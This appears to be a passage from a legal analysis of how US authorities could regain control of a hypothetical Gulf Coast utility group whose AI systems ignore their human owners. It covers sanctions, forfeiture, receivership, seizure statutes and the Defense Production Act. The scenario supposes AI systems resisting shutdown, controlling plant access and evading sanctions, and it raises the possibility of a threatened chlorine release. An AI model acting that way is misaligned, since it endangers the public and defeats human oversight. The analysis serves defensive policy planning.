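A power cut could be useful after the marshals arrived, because it would set a deadline if the staff could not get into the control system. Cutting the power earlier would be a mistake, because the AI systems would immediately detect the attempt to stop them and would have three days to respond while still controlling the chlorine plant. If a generator then failed, the AI systems might shut down before anyone had taken over the valves.

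In version A, the owner could end the matter in the first hour with an instruction, and the court application would only be a precaution. In version B, the owners could ask their contractors to help and consent to a search of the data centre, which would remove the need for a warrant. In version C, prosecutors would serve the American subsidiary that owned the building and try to get a search warrant at the same time. Marshals can carry out a warrant without anyone's consent, so version C need not take much longer if investigators have evidence of a crime. Without that evidence, the government would depend on an injunction and on workers willing to follow it.

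### If the model runs on the group's own machines

An order to the developer is of little use if the model is on the group's own machines. The developer can stop providing updates and technical help, but it cannot shut down a copy it does not host. In the hacking agent example, the licence restricted what the firm could build and sell but gave the developer no way to turn the agent off. Bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a means of shutting down their products, but this might not work on a copy that a customer had modified.

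An export-control letter would also do less. In version C, Commerce could use one to forbid the group's American companies to transfer the weights to their foreign parent. The letter would have a firmer legal basis than the Anthropic order because weights are the clearest case of a technology, but the AI systems would decide whether to obey it. It might have no legal force if the group used a model whose weights anyone can download, since the export rules generally exclude published software.

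The second and fourth steps on the ladder would also be weaker. A cloud provider can suspend a customer that breaks its rules, and a commercial data centre has managers who are independent of its customers. Here the group owns the building, and the AI systems may control its doors, network and generators. The court order would need to name the technicians who work there, the building's internet carriers, the firm that services its generators and its diesel suppliers. Marshals should bring their own engineers in case none of these people can get in.

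Investigators would also have to look for copies of the model. The developer of a hosted model knows where it runs, but the group could have stored the weights at the port terminal, at the power plant or with a customer abroad. The application should cover searches of the group's other American sites at the same time. Invoices from chip suppliers would help show which sites had enough computing power to run the model.

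## Block its money and trade with sanctions

Even if the AI systems kept running, the Gulf group would have to buy gas, pay 2,500 workers and collect about $8 million a day from customers. Most of that money passes through banks, which usually carry out a Treasury order within hours. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president stop such payments without going to court first, but only if the case has a strong enough foreign connection. The Institute for Law & AI ranks IEEPA among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI, well ahead of section 706 of the Communications Act.

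### From an emergency to a frozen account

Using IEEPA against the foreign holding company in version C would take six steps:

1. The president identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. All or a substantial part of the threat must come from outside the United States.
2. The president declares a national emergency over that threat. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* requires a new declaration for each new threat, so an existing emergency over Iran, for example, would not cover an AI-run company.
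3. The president signs an executive order that describes whom the Treasury may sanction, and reports to Congress immediately and then every six months.
4. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) finds that the holding company fits the description and adds it to a public list. This is called designation.
5. Banks and everyone else under US jurisdiction must freeze, or block, the company's property.
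6. OFAC issues licences for dealings that it wants to allow. A general licence covers anyone whose transaction meets its terms, and a specific licence covers one applicant.

Sanctions orders normally take effect without advance notice because the target, especially an AI system, could move its money in minutes. IEEPA also lets the Treasury block property during an investigation and require people to produce records about foreign interests in property. A gas company or bank that complies in good faith is protected from lawsuits, which would matter to a supplier that wanted to stop dealing with the group but feared being sued for breach of contract.

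The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC can impose it without proving intent, so it would not have to work out what an AI system knew. A wilful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for an individual.

IEEPA does not let the president restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or trade in "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on these exceptions to stop restrictions on the video app TikTok. The AI systems could therefore keep emailing their suppliers, but the suppliers could not fill emailed orders. The group might also argue that the answers its AI systems sell to foreign customers are informational materials, but that argument would not protect its sales of electricity or chlorine.

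### Why foreign ownership decides the matter

The blocking power covers "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". In version C the holding company is foreign and owns the whole group, so it has an interest in everything the group owns. The government would still have to show that the threat came substantially from abroad. It could point to the holding company's legal power over the plants and to any instructions, money or computing from abroad. This argument would be weaker if the holding company were only a mailing address, because the AI systems run in a data centre on the US coast.

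Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked automatically if one or more blocked persons together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If OFAC designated the foreign parent, it would also block the American subsidiaries that own the power plant, the chlorine plant, the port terminal and the data centre. The rule is based on ownership, not control, so if the AI systems ran a fifth company that the parent did not own, OFAC would have to designate it separately.

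Versions A and B mostly fall outside IEEPA because their owners are in the United States. If the owner in version A were a foreign citizen, the property would qualify, but the threat might still not count as foreign. Even an American owner could have foreign lenders or minority shareholders, and the group has customers in three allied countries. The government could argue that a foreigner has an interest in property such as a loan from a foreign bank or a cargo already sold to a foreign buyer.

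Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago refused to lift a freeze on an Illinois charity. An American corporation held title to the charity's assets, but the court thought the relevant interest could belong to the foreigners who benefited from them. The government might use this decision in version B if the group's profits went abroad.

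The software is another possible foreign connection. If the group ran on a model licensed from a foreign developer, the developer would have an interest in the model's copyright, and the Treasury could perhaps forbid licence payments. It would be hard to argue that the developer also had an interest in the power plant. The president would also need to explain why a threat from plants and owners in the United States was substantially foreign. If an order relied only on the model's origin, a court would probably see it as an attempt to avoid the limits Congress wrote into IEEPA.

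Freezing an American company's property also raises a constitutional problem. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before blocking an Oregon charity's assets. That decision does not bind courts on the Gulf Coast, but lawyers for an American subsidiary would cite it, even in version C.

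### What the tariff ruling changed

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but six of the nine justices concluded that this power does not include taxing them. The decision leaves ordinary sanctions intact. The majority said the statute's verbs authorise actions to sanction foreign actors or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", such as blocking imports and prohibiting transactions. An order blocking the holding company in version C would be a familiar use of IEEPA.

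The ruling makes unusual uses of IEEPA riskier. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception to it for emergency statutes. They also took as evidence against the claimed power that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly 50 years. The other three reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation, so there was no majority for applying the doctrine to IEEPA. Still, the government would be unwise to assume that a serious danger will lead a court to read a vague phrase broadly.

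This could matter in version C because IEEPA also lets the president "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which a foreigner has an interest. Read literally, those words might support an order requiring the group's subsidiaries to keep the power plant running under human supervision. No president is known to have used IEEPA to run a power plant, and a court might expect clearer words from Congress before allowing it.

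An order to move money would be easier to defend. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA let the president order the transfer of frozen Iranian assets. A similar order might require a bank to move the Gulf group's cash to an account the AI systems could not use. In the tariff case, the court called *Dames & Moore* "exceedingly narrow", so government lawyers could not treat it as a general permission. The court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

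### Whether the Treasury could designate an AI

Treasury regulations define a "person" as an individual or an entity, and an "entity" as a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup or other organisation. An AI system is not an individual in the ordinary sense. A single program would also be hard to call a group, though many cooperating agents might look more like one. In the Gulf case, OFAC does not need to settle whether an AI system is a "person", because it can designate the company and list, as identifying information, the names, email addresses and digital wallets that the AI systems use.

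The closest court case concerned Tornado Cash, software that hides the source of cryptocurrency by pooling many users' deposits. The Treasury had alleged that it helped launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group, according to Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. In 2022 OFAC designated Tornado Cash as an entity and listed the addresses of its smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, and six users sued.

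Some of the programs could still be changed, but not the important ones. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' control over at least twenty of them. After that, nobody could alter or delete those programs or stop a person from using them.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) held for a federal appeals court that these unalterable programs were not property under IEEPA. The statute does not define property, so the court used the ordinary meaning, something a person can own. Ownership requires at least some control, and above all the right to exclude others, which nobody had over the programs.

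The Treasury pointed out that its own definition of property includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The court answered that everything in the definition is something a person can own, and that the programs were neither contracts nor services anyway. It also rejected an analogy with patents and copyrights, because Tornado Cash did not profit from the unalterable programs. Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains that the court rejected the trial judge's comparison to a vending machine because a vending machine, unlike these programs, has an owner.

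Willett also noted that the sanctions could not stop the programs. North Korean hackers could still use them to withdraw money, while ordinary users risked liability if a stranger sent them funds through Tornado Cash. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash qualified as a person or entity. The trial judge had decided that it did, so the government might still be able to designate an organisation that runs through software.

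The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It said it had used its discretion because of "novel legal and policy issues", according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025). In its *Notice* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice told the trial court that the case was now moot. The users who had sued objected that the government wanted to avoid a judgment so that it could reimpose the sanctions, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. In April the judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the designation, as Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al* reports.

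*Van Loon* binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so it would apply directly on much of the Gulf Coast. It would probably not protect the group, because the AI systems run on company-owned servers, and anyone with physical control of those servers can change the software, delete it or shut other people out. In *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, BCLP also expects the reasoning not to apply to networks that somebody still controls.

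In version C, the group might argue that nobody controls its software. A judge would have to decide whether the law requires practical control or only a legal right to control. Under the opinion, the main question is whether a thing can be owned. That favours the government, because the company could own and sell its servers even if no human was directing it. The answer might differ for a copy of the AI that ran on a public network nobody could switch off. Sanctions would have little practical effect on such a copy, but they could still block the plants it was trying to control.

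### The cyber order and the terrorist lists

A 2015 executive order allows sanctions over harmful cyber activity, including against people responsible for hacking that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The activity must come substantially from outside the United States, and a June 2025 amendment limited the main designation powers to foreign persons. The order would not cover the AI systems' normal operation of their own plants. If the foreign holding company attacked another grid operator's network, the Treasury could use the order without a new declaration of emergency. Without such an attack, the president would need to write an order for version C that described the actual danger, such as a foreign-owned company operating infrastructure that people could not regain control of.

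The State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations is even less suitable. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, the secretary of state can list only a foreign organisation that engages in terrorism, or has the capability and intent to do so, and that threatens US nationals or national security. No statute creates an equivalent list for domestic groups. President Trump's order of September 2025 called the antifa movement a domestic terrorist organisation, but it did not make supporting the movement a crime, whereas supporting a listed foreign group is one.

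Versions A and B therefore fail the foreign organisation test. Version C might pass it, but the group has not attacked anyone, and running a plant without human direction is not terrorism. A threat to release chlorine unless the government withdrew an order could count as terrorism. The Treasury has a separate terrorism programme under IEEPA that can cover Americans who support designated foreigners, but it would help in version B only if there were a foreign terrorist to support.

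### Rusal and the price of aluminium

In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska, his holding company EN+ and Rusal, which made about 6% of the world's aluminium. EN+ owned roughly 48% of Rusal, so the 50 percent rule did not block Rusal automatically. The Treasury therefore named Rusal separately, on the ground that EN+ owned or controlled it.

The price of aluminium rose from about $2,000 a tonne to more than $2,700 in under two weeks. Buyers could not easily replace the metal, and banks and shipping firms avoided Rusal even where a licence allowed them to deal with it. European governments worried about Rusal's refinery at Aughinish in Ireland, which supplied other companies' smelters. Aluminium prices fell sharply on 23 April, the day the Treasury moved the deadline for winding down contracts from June to October and said that Rusal could escape the sanctions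 if Deripaska gave up control.

The sanctions ended in January 2019 after a change of ownership. Deripaska reduced his stake in EN+ from about 70% to just under 45%, and an agreement limited his votes to 35%. Independent directors took most of the seats on EN+'s board, and the companies agreed to regular reporting. Deripaska himself remained under sanctions. Fifty-seven senators supported a measure to stop the deal, three fewer than it needed.

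The Gulf group is much smaller than Rusal, and blocking it would have little effect on world prices. The local effects could be worse, because a region cannot quickly import 40% of its electricity, while aluminium buyers can use stocks or import metal. Rusal's exit from sanctions would also be hard to copy. Deripaska could negotiate and sign the agreement, and he had a personal interest in saving the value of his shares. In version C, the AI systems might draft an offer to sell the plants, but officials would need to know who could bind the holding company and be sure that the same systems would not keep running the plants for the buyer.

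### Lafarge's payments in Syria

Companies might want to keep trading with the group because the region needs its plants. The French cement maker Lafarge had a commercial reason to keep its plant in northern Syria open during the civil war. In 2013 and 2014 it paid about $5.9 million to Islamic State and the Nusra Front, which the United States had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. Lafarge paid to let workers and trucks pass and to buy raw materials, and some of the payments rose with its cement sales. Its Syrian subsidiary took in about $70 million from sales over that period.

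In October 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to provide material support to the two groups, and agreed to pay about $778 million. In 2021 France's highest criminal court held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knowingly pays millions to an organisation with a purely criminal purpose, even if it pays only to stay in business. In April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism and fined it €1.125 million, the maximum for a company. The investigation into crimes against humanity is a separate case.

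A supplier in the Gulf case would face much less risk while the group was not on any list, because buying electricity from an AI-run company is legal. Once OFAC designated the group's parent, a payment without a licence could violate IEEPA even if it kept a hospital supplied. The much heavier liability for supporting terrorists would arise only if the group also met the conditions for a terrorist listing. The absence of human managers inside the group would not protect its suppliers, because they have human managers of their own, as Lafarge did when it chose to pay.

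### Licences that must issue on the same day

If OFAC designated the foreign parent in version C without issuing any licences, the 50 percent rule would block all four sites. Anyone who worked a shift would be providing a service to a blocked company, and the payroll bank would have to stop wages. The gas supplier would stop deliveries. Gas plants generally have little fuel on site, so the region could lose 900 MW within hours. Water utilities could not buy the group's chlorine, and an engineer who repaired a leaking tank could be breaking the law.

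The Treasury has avoided this kind of result on the Gulf Coast before. In January 2019 it sanctioned Venezuela's state oil company, which owned the American refiner Citgo. The 50 percent rule would have blocked Citgo's large refineries in Louisiana and Texas. On the same day, OFAC issued a general licence that let companies keep dealing with Citgo, but payments for Venezuelan oil had to go into blocked accounts.

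In the Gulf case, OFAC should publish at least these licences together with the designation:

| Licensed activity | What would happen without it | Suggested condition |
|---|---|---|
| Work, wages and benefits | Operators leave, or work illegally and unpaid | Payments only to workers already on the payroll |
| Gas purchases and electricity sales | The region loses up to 40% of its supply | Payments go straight to the gas companies; revenue goes into a blocked account |
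| Chlorine sales to water utilities | Utilities run down their disinfectant stocks | Existing customers and normal quantities |
| Safety work, repairs and emergency services | Faults at the chlorine plant go unrepaired | No limit on who may do the work |
| Unloading and departure of ships at the terminal | Crews and cargo cannot leave | A short deadline |
| Work by public officials and court-appointed managers | Officials need separate permission to enter or run the sites | None |

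The government would keep most of its leverage after issuing these licences. If each worker costs $100,000 a year, wages and benefits come to nearly $700,000 a day. An efficient 900 MW plant at full output would burn about $600,000 of gas a day at $4 per million British thermal units. Together, labour and gas would use about $1.3 million of the $8 million the group takes in daily. Repairs, raw materials and taxes would use some of the rest, and the remainder would build up in a blocked account.

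OFAC could also stop transfers to the foreign parent and purchases of new computer chips, rented computing and other companies by not licensing them. But it should license diesel for the data centre's generators until workers have taken control of the chlorine plant.

The most useful condition would require a named human to sign for every payment from the blocked account. OFAC could impose it under IEEPA, which lets the president act through "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". The bank would then ignore payment instructions from the AI systems. This would weaken the systems' operating control, because shift managers and suppliers would learn that only the human signatory could pay them, but it would not give the signatory the passwords to the plants.

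The AI systems might try to evade the sanctions with cryptocurrency or accounts abroad. Foreign banks often avoid blocked companies to protect their access to dollars, but their own governments could require this only through national law or, if the Security Council agreed, UN sanctions. Large physical deliveries are harder to hide than payments. A gas pipeline company would notice if an unfamiliar foreign account began paying for a blocked 900 MW plant's fuel, and would risk a penalty if it accepted the money.

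In versions A and B, the owners would have to ask the bank to require a human signature, because the Treasury usually could not require one itself. The owner in version A could do this by phone. In version B, the bank would first want proof that the callers were the lawful directors, and the AI systems might send it documents as evidence that they were not. If the operating agreement had taken away the owners' authority over the accounts, the government would need either a court order to freeze the money or grounds for forfeiture.

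## Take possession of the plants: forfeiture, receivership and presidential seizure

Sanctions would limit what the Gulf group could buy, but the same AI systems would still run its plants. To replace those systems, the government could ask a court to order the property forfeited because of its link to a crime. It could also ask a court to dissolve the company or appoint someone else to run it. The president could seize the plants without going to court first if a statute allowed it.

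The table compares these routes. The times are rough estimates for an urgent case.

| Route | Speed | What the government has to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil forfeiture | Days for a restraining order; months or years for title | A link between the property and a listed crime | The government owns the property |
| Dissolution by a state | Months or years | Serious abuse of the company's legal powers | The company's assets are sold |
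| Federal receivership | Days | A legal claim, and a danger that a milder order would not remove | The court's appointee runs the company |
| Racketeering suit | Days for interim orders; years for a final one | A pattern of listed crimes | Owners must sell, or the court reorganises the company |
| Presidential seizure | Hours, once the conditions exist | Usually war or a refused government order | The government runs the plant and pays rent |

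### Civil forfeiture

Civil forfeiture is an action against the property itself (in rem) and does not require a prior conviction. The government must still show that a crime took place and that the statute covers the property's connection to that crime.

The main statute, section 981 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, lets the government claim the proceeds of a long list of crimes, including wire fraud, bribery, hacking and sanctions violations. The list includes felonies under the federal laws on water pollution, drinking water and hazardous waste, but not those under the Clean Air Act. The government could therefore claim money that the Gulf group earned by illegally dumping other firms' chemical waste. False reports about air pollution would not by themselves justify a claim.

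The proceeds of a crime would rarely include a whole plant. If the group built its power plant with lawfully earned money and later committed fraud, it could forfeit the profits of the fraud but not the plant. The money-laundering rules go further because they cover any property "involved in" the offence, which can include a business used to disguise criminal income. The computer crime statute allows forfeiture of equipment used for hacking, such as the servers in the data centre. An organisation that plans or commits a federal crime of terrorism against the United States can lose everything it owns.

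Most of these crimes require knowledge or intent, so the difficulty of finding a guilty mind in an AI-run company would affect forfeiture as well as prosecution. The government would not have to name the guilty person, but it would need evidence that there was one. Since a reform in 2000, it has had to show only that its case is more likely than not to be true, which is a lower standard than in a criminal trial. If it claims that someone used the property to commit the crime, it must also show a substantial connection between the property and the crime.

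Under section 983(j), a judge can protect the property before trial by issuing a restraining order or appointing a custodian. The judge can issue a restraining order for up to 14 days without notifying the owner if notice would put the property at risk. Land and buildings have more protection, because the government normally cannot seize them before judgment without a hearing. A judge can make an exception in an emergency, but only if a milder order would not prevent the property's sale, destruction or continued unlawful use. Proof that the AI systems had ignored a restraining order would help the government meet that test.

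Anyone who wants to keep the property must file a claim, usually within 35 days after the government sends notice. A human would have to sign the claim for the company under penalty of perjury. The government can then send written questions about the claimant's identity and connection with the property. In version C, officials would learn who was willing to act for the holding company if somebody signed, and could ask for a default judgment if nobody did.

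Owners can defeat a forfeiture by proving that they did not know about the crime, or that they did everything reasonable to stop it once they found out. The statute gives examples, such as promptly telling the police and trying to withdraw the offender's permission to use the property. The owners in version B might do both on the first day, but the plants belong to the company, and courts generally do not let shareholders claim a company's property as their own. The judge would have to decide whether the company itself "knew" what its AI systems were doing, and no court is known to have settled that question.

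A contested forfeiture case can take many years. In 2008 the government began proceedings over an office tower at 650 Fifth Avenue in New York, which it linked to Iran. A jury sided with the government in 2017, but an appeals court threw out the verdict in 2019. The Gulf group could also argue that losing a power plant was grossly disproportionate to the offence, and a judge who agreed would have to reduce the forfeiture.

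### Dissolution and custodians

A state attorney general can ask a court to dissolve a company that has seriously abused its legal powers. Delaware's Court of Chancery, for example, can revoke a corporation's charter or cancel an LLC's registration, and appoint someone to wind up the business. Only the state where a company was formed can dissolve it this way. If the Gulf companies were formed in Delaware and their plants were in Louisiana, Louisiana could withdraw their permission to do business there but could not dissolve them.

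Judges are reluctant to dissolve an organisation that still does lawful work. In 2020 New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, over its leaders' spending. A judge rejected dissolution in 2022 but let other claims proceed. The Gulf group supplies 40% of a region's electricity, so a judge would have even more reason to look for a milder remedy. Dissolution would also end in a sale of the plants, and the buyer would get the AI systems with them unless someone had already replaced those systems.

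A custodian can keep a business going. Delaware lets shareholders ask the Court of Chancery to appoint one if, for example, a deadlock among the directors threatens the corporation with irreparable harm. In 2015 the court ordered a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could no longer work together. The government is not a shareholder, so in the Gulf case the owners would have to apply.

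If the group is an LLC, a member can ask the court to dissolve it when it is no longer reasonably practicable to carry on the business as the operating agreement provides. This would be little help in version B if the agreement gave every decision to the AI, because the business would be running as agreed.

### Federal receivers

Receivership, in which a court appoints someone to control a company or its property, is probably the most useful court remedy in the Gulf case. Creditors and financial regulators often ask for it, but it can also work for infrastructure. In November 2022 the Justice Department sued the city of Jackson, Mississippi, under the Safe Drinking Water Act after its water system failed. A federal judge put Ted Henifin, an experienced utility manager, in charge of the system in a role much like a receiver's. The city had agreed, so the case is weaker evidence of what a court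 would do to an unwilling company.

In *Gordon v. Washington* (1935), the Supreme Court described receivership as a means to some other legitimate end, so a court will not appoint a receiver just because it dislikes how a company is run. The government would need an underlying claim, such as an EPA suit over danger from the chlorine plant, and would have to explain why an injunction was not enough. In version B, this would be easy to explain if the owners had already tried and failed to carry out an order. In version A, the owner could comply with an injunction, so the judge would probably refuse to appoint a receiver.

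The claim would also have to justify taking more than one plant. A judge might readily let a receiver run the chlorine plant but ask why the receiver should take the data centre too. The best answer would be technical evidence that computers in the data centre controlled the chlorine valves. One receiver could take charge of property in several federal districts by filing copies of the complaint and the order in each within ten days of being appointed. Federal law requires receivers who run a business to obey state law, so the plants' permits and safety rules would still apply.

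### Racketeering suits

The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) lets the government ask a court to force a change of ownership without a criminal conviction. In a civil suit, the court can order people to give up their interest in a business and restrict their future activities. It can also reorganise or dissolve the business, but must provide for the rights of innocent people. The government has to prove a pattern of racketeering, which requires at least two related crimes from a statutory list within ten years and a threat that they will continue. The list includes fraud, extortion and money laundering, but not pollution.

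The Justice Department sued a New Jersey branch of the Teamsters union under RICO in 1982, because organised crime had long dominated it. Court-appointed trustees ran the branch from 1986 to 1999. The remedy was slow, but it dealt with the problem, which was that particular people held power in the union. If a court ordered the owners in version B to sell their shares, the shares would have new owners, but the AI systems would carry on as before.

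### Truman and the steel mills

All these remedies start with a judge. In April 1952 President Truman tried to take over most of the country's steel mills without one. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for one minute past midnight on 9 April. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. According to FindLaw's text of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government. Truman's order allowed the companies to keep paying dividends.

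Truman could instead have sought to delay the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, but Congress had passed that law over his veto, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 and Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either, and called the DPA procedure "much too cumbersome". It argued instead that the president had inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe.

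The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black, writing for the court, found no statute that authorised the seizure. He also found no authority in the Constitution, because command of the armed forces does not include a power to seize private property to keep a labour dispute from halting production. Congress could have authorised the seizure, but in 1947 it had rejected a proposal for such a power.

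Justice Frankfurter added that Congress had provided for seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits such as a fixed period or a defined emergency. He left open whether a president could make a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. A president facing an immediate chlorine release might try to rely on that possibility, but Frankfurter raised it in a separate opinion that the court did not adopt.

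The most influential opinion was also a separate one. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation, and has the greatest power.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In this "zone of twilight", the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
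3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will, and has the least power.

Jackson thought Truman had acted against Congress's will, because Congress had provided other ways to deal with the problem. A court might say the same about a seizure of the Gulf power plant. Congress lets the government take over nuclear plants and dams in some circumstances, but it lets the Energy Department only issue orders to gas plants. A judge could reasonably conclude that Congress considered takeovers of power plants and decided which to allow.

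### The seizure statutes that remain

A president who relied on one of the surviving seizure statutes would be in a much stronger legal position than Truman was, but each statute applies only in narrow circumstances.

| Statute | Trigger | Property covered | Problem in the Gulf case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | Any plant, mine or other facility of that company | The group might fill the order |
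| The same section's steel clause | A steelmaker refuses to reserve output for military needs | Steel plants | The group makes no steel |
| Title 10, section 4882 | War or imminent war, and a refused order | Plants that can make arms or necessary military supplies | Needs both war and a refusal |
| Title 10, section 2644 | War | Transport systems | Might cover the port terminal, but nothing else |
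| Federal Power Act, section 16 | A written presidential order that national safety demands it | Hydroelectric projects with a federal licence | The power plant burns gas |
| IEEPA's confiscation clause | Armed hostilities, or an attack by foreigners | Property of foreigners who planned, aided or joined in them | The holding company has done none of these |

The wartime conditions may be easier to meet than they seem, because the United States was at war with Iran in late 2026. But Congress had not declared war, and courts have sometimes read "time of war" to mean a declared war. Even if the war counted, section 4882 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, would allow a seizure only after the group had refused a suitable order.

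Section 18 is the best fit because it applies in peacetime. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, the president places an order for goods that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, and the company must give the order the required priority. If the company refuses or does not deliver on time, the president can immediately take possession of its plant and operate it, paying a fair rent. An order worth more than $25 million requires 60 days' notice to Congress.

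Suppose the government ordered chlorine to treat drinking water at military bases, an order that would cost far less than $25 million. If the AI systems ignored the order, the president could seize the chlorine plant. They could avoid the seizure by delivering the chlorine on time. A court might object if the military did not need the chlorine and officials had placed the order only hoping it would be refused.

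The government would have difficulty seizing the data centre under the same order. Section 18 covers "any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company that refused, but the government must operate the facility to produce the goods it requires. Its lawyers could argue that the data centre was part of production because it directed the chlorine plant. That argument would probably fail if a separate subsidiary owned the data centre.

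The government can also force the sale of property through eminent domain. Under the Declaration of Taking Act, it owns the land and buildings as soon as it files a declaration and deposits the estimated price with the court. This could take a day, but the agency taking the property would need authority from Congress to acquire that kind of property and money to pay for it.

### What the Defense Production Act can still do

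Congress let Title II of the DPA, the requisition title, expire in 1953, so a president could not use it to seize the Gulf plants. Commentators still often describe the DPA as a power to take over factories. The titles on prices and wages, labour disputes and consumer credit expired at the same time, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The most important remaining powers are in Title I. A priority order makes a company fill the government's contract before its other customers' contracts. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) reports that the Defense Department uses this power more than 300,000 times a year. An allocation order can direct materials, services and facilities to particular uses. The president can use an allocation order to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence,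 and that defence needs cannot be met in any other way.

The first Trump administration used the allocation power in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country, although the Institute for Law & AI states that no administration has used it since the Cold War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic.

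In the Gulf case, the DPA would probably be most useful against companies outside the group. Officials could require the gas supplier to keep delivering to the power plant. They could also require the firm that maintains the plants' control systems to send engineers to the Gulf before sending them to other customers. Baker notes that the government directed energy sales under the DPA during California's energy crisis of 2000–2001.

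An order to the group itself could require it to supply chlorine to water utilities before other customers. It could not replace the group's managers, and it could not make the 2,500 workers stay, because Title I excludes employment contracts. The maximum fine for a wilful violation is $10,000, which would not deter a company that takes in $8 million a day, though the maximum prison sentence of one year might deter a manager.

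Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a later extension to 30 September 2026. A stopgap law signed on 2 September extended the government's defence production powers again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The extensions listed near it in the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) text run to 11 December 2026, so the DPA was probably in force at the start of December but due to expire within days.

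CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that lawmakers had no agreed plan for the deadline when they returned to Washington on 30 November. If the DPA lapsed again, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, but they could arguably still place orders under some already rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Officials in the Gulf case should therefore check the date before drafting an order.

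### The threat to use the DPA against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by the end of the week. Anthropic did not want the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein considers two demands the government might have made: to supply Claude without contractual limits on those uses, or to retrain the model to remove its built-in safety restrictions.

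If the government demanded the model without the contractual limits, it could say it wanted the same model on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of its service and that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation power's broad wording arguably favours the government. Retraining would be harder to compel, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product.

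Some agencies believe the DPA lets the government force a company to make things it does not normally supply. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to say so clearly. The Commerce Department's rules partly support Baker, since they generally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine.

No DPA order is known to have followed. The administration instead moved to exclude Anthropic from defence work as a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein found it hard to reconcile that label with a threat based on the company's technology being essential. The dispute left the limits of compelled production untested.

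The Gulf group already sells electricity and chlorine, so a DPA order for either would be easier to defend than an order to retrain Claude. An order to let humans run the turbines would be much harder, because it would not be for a product. Government lawyers could describe human control as a condition on allocating a facility, since the statute allows allocation "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. This would stretch the wording a long way, and a court might see it as an attempt to restore the requisition power that Congress let lapse.

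The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects the US government to seek access to private AI companies and influence over their decisions before it considers owning them. It notes that a direct takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property that would take a long time to settle. Seeking access and influence suits a laboratory with managers who can negotiate, but it would be less useful for a power plant run by an AI that ignored the plant's owners.

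### The three routes in versions A, B and C

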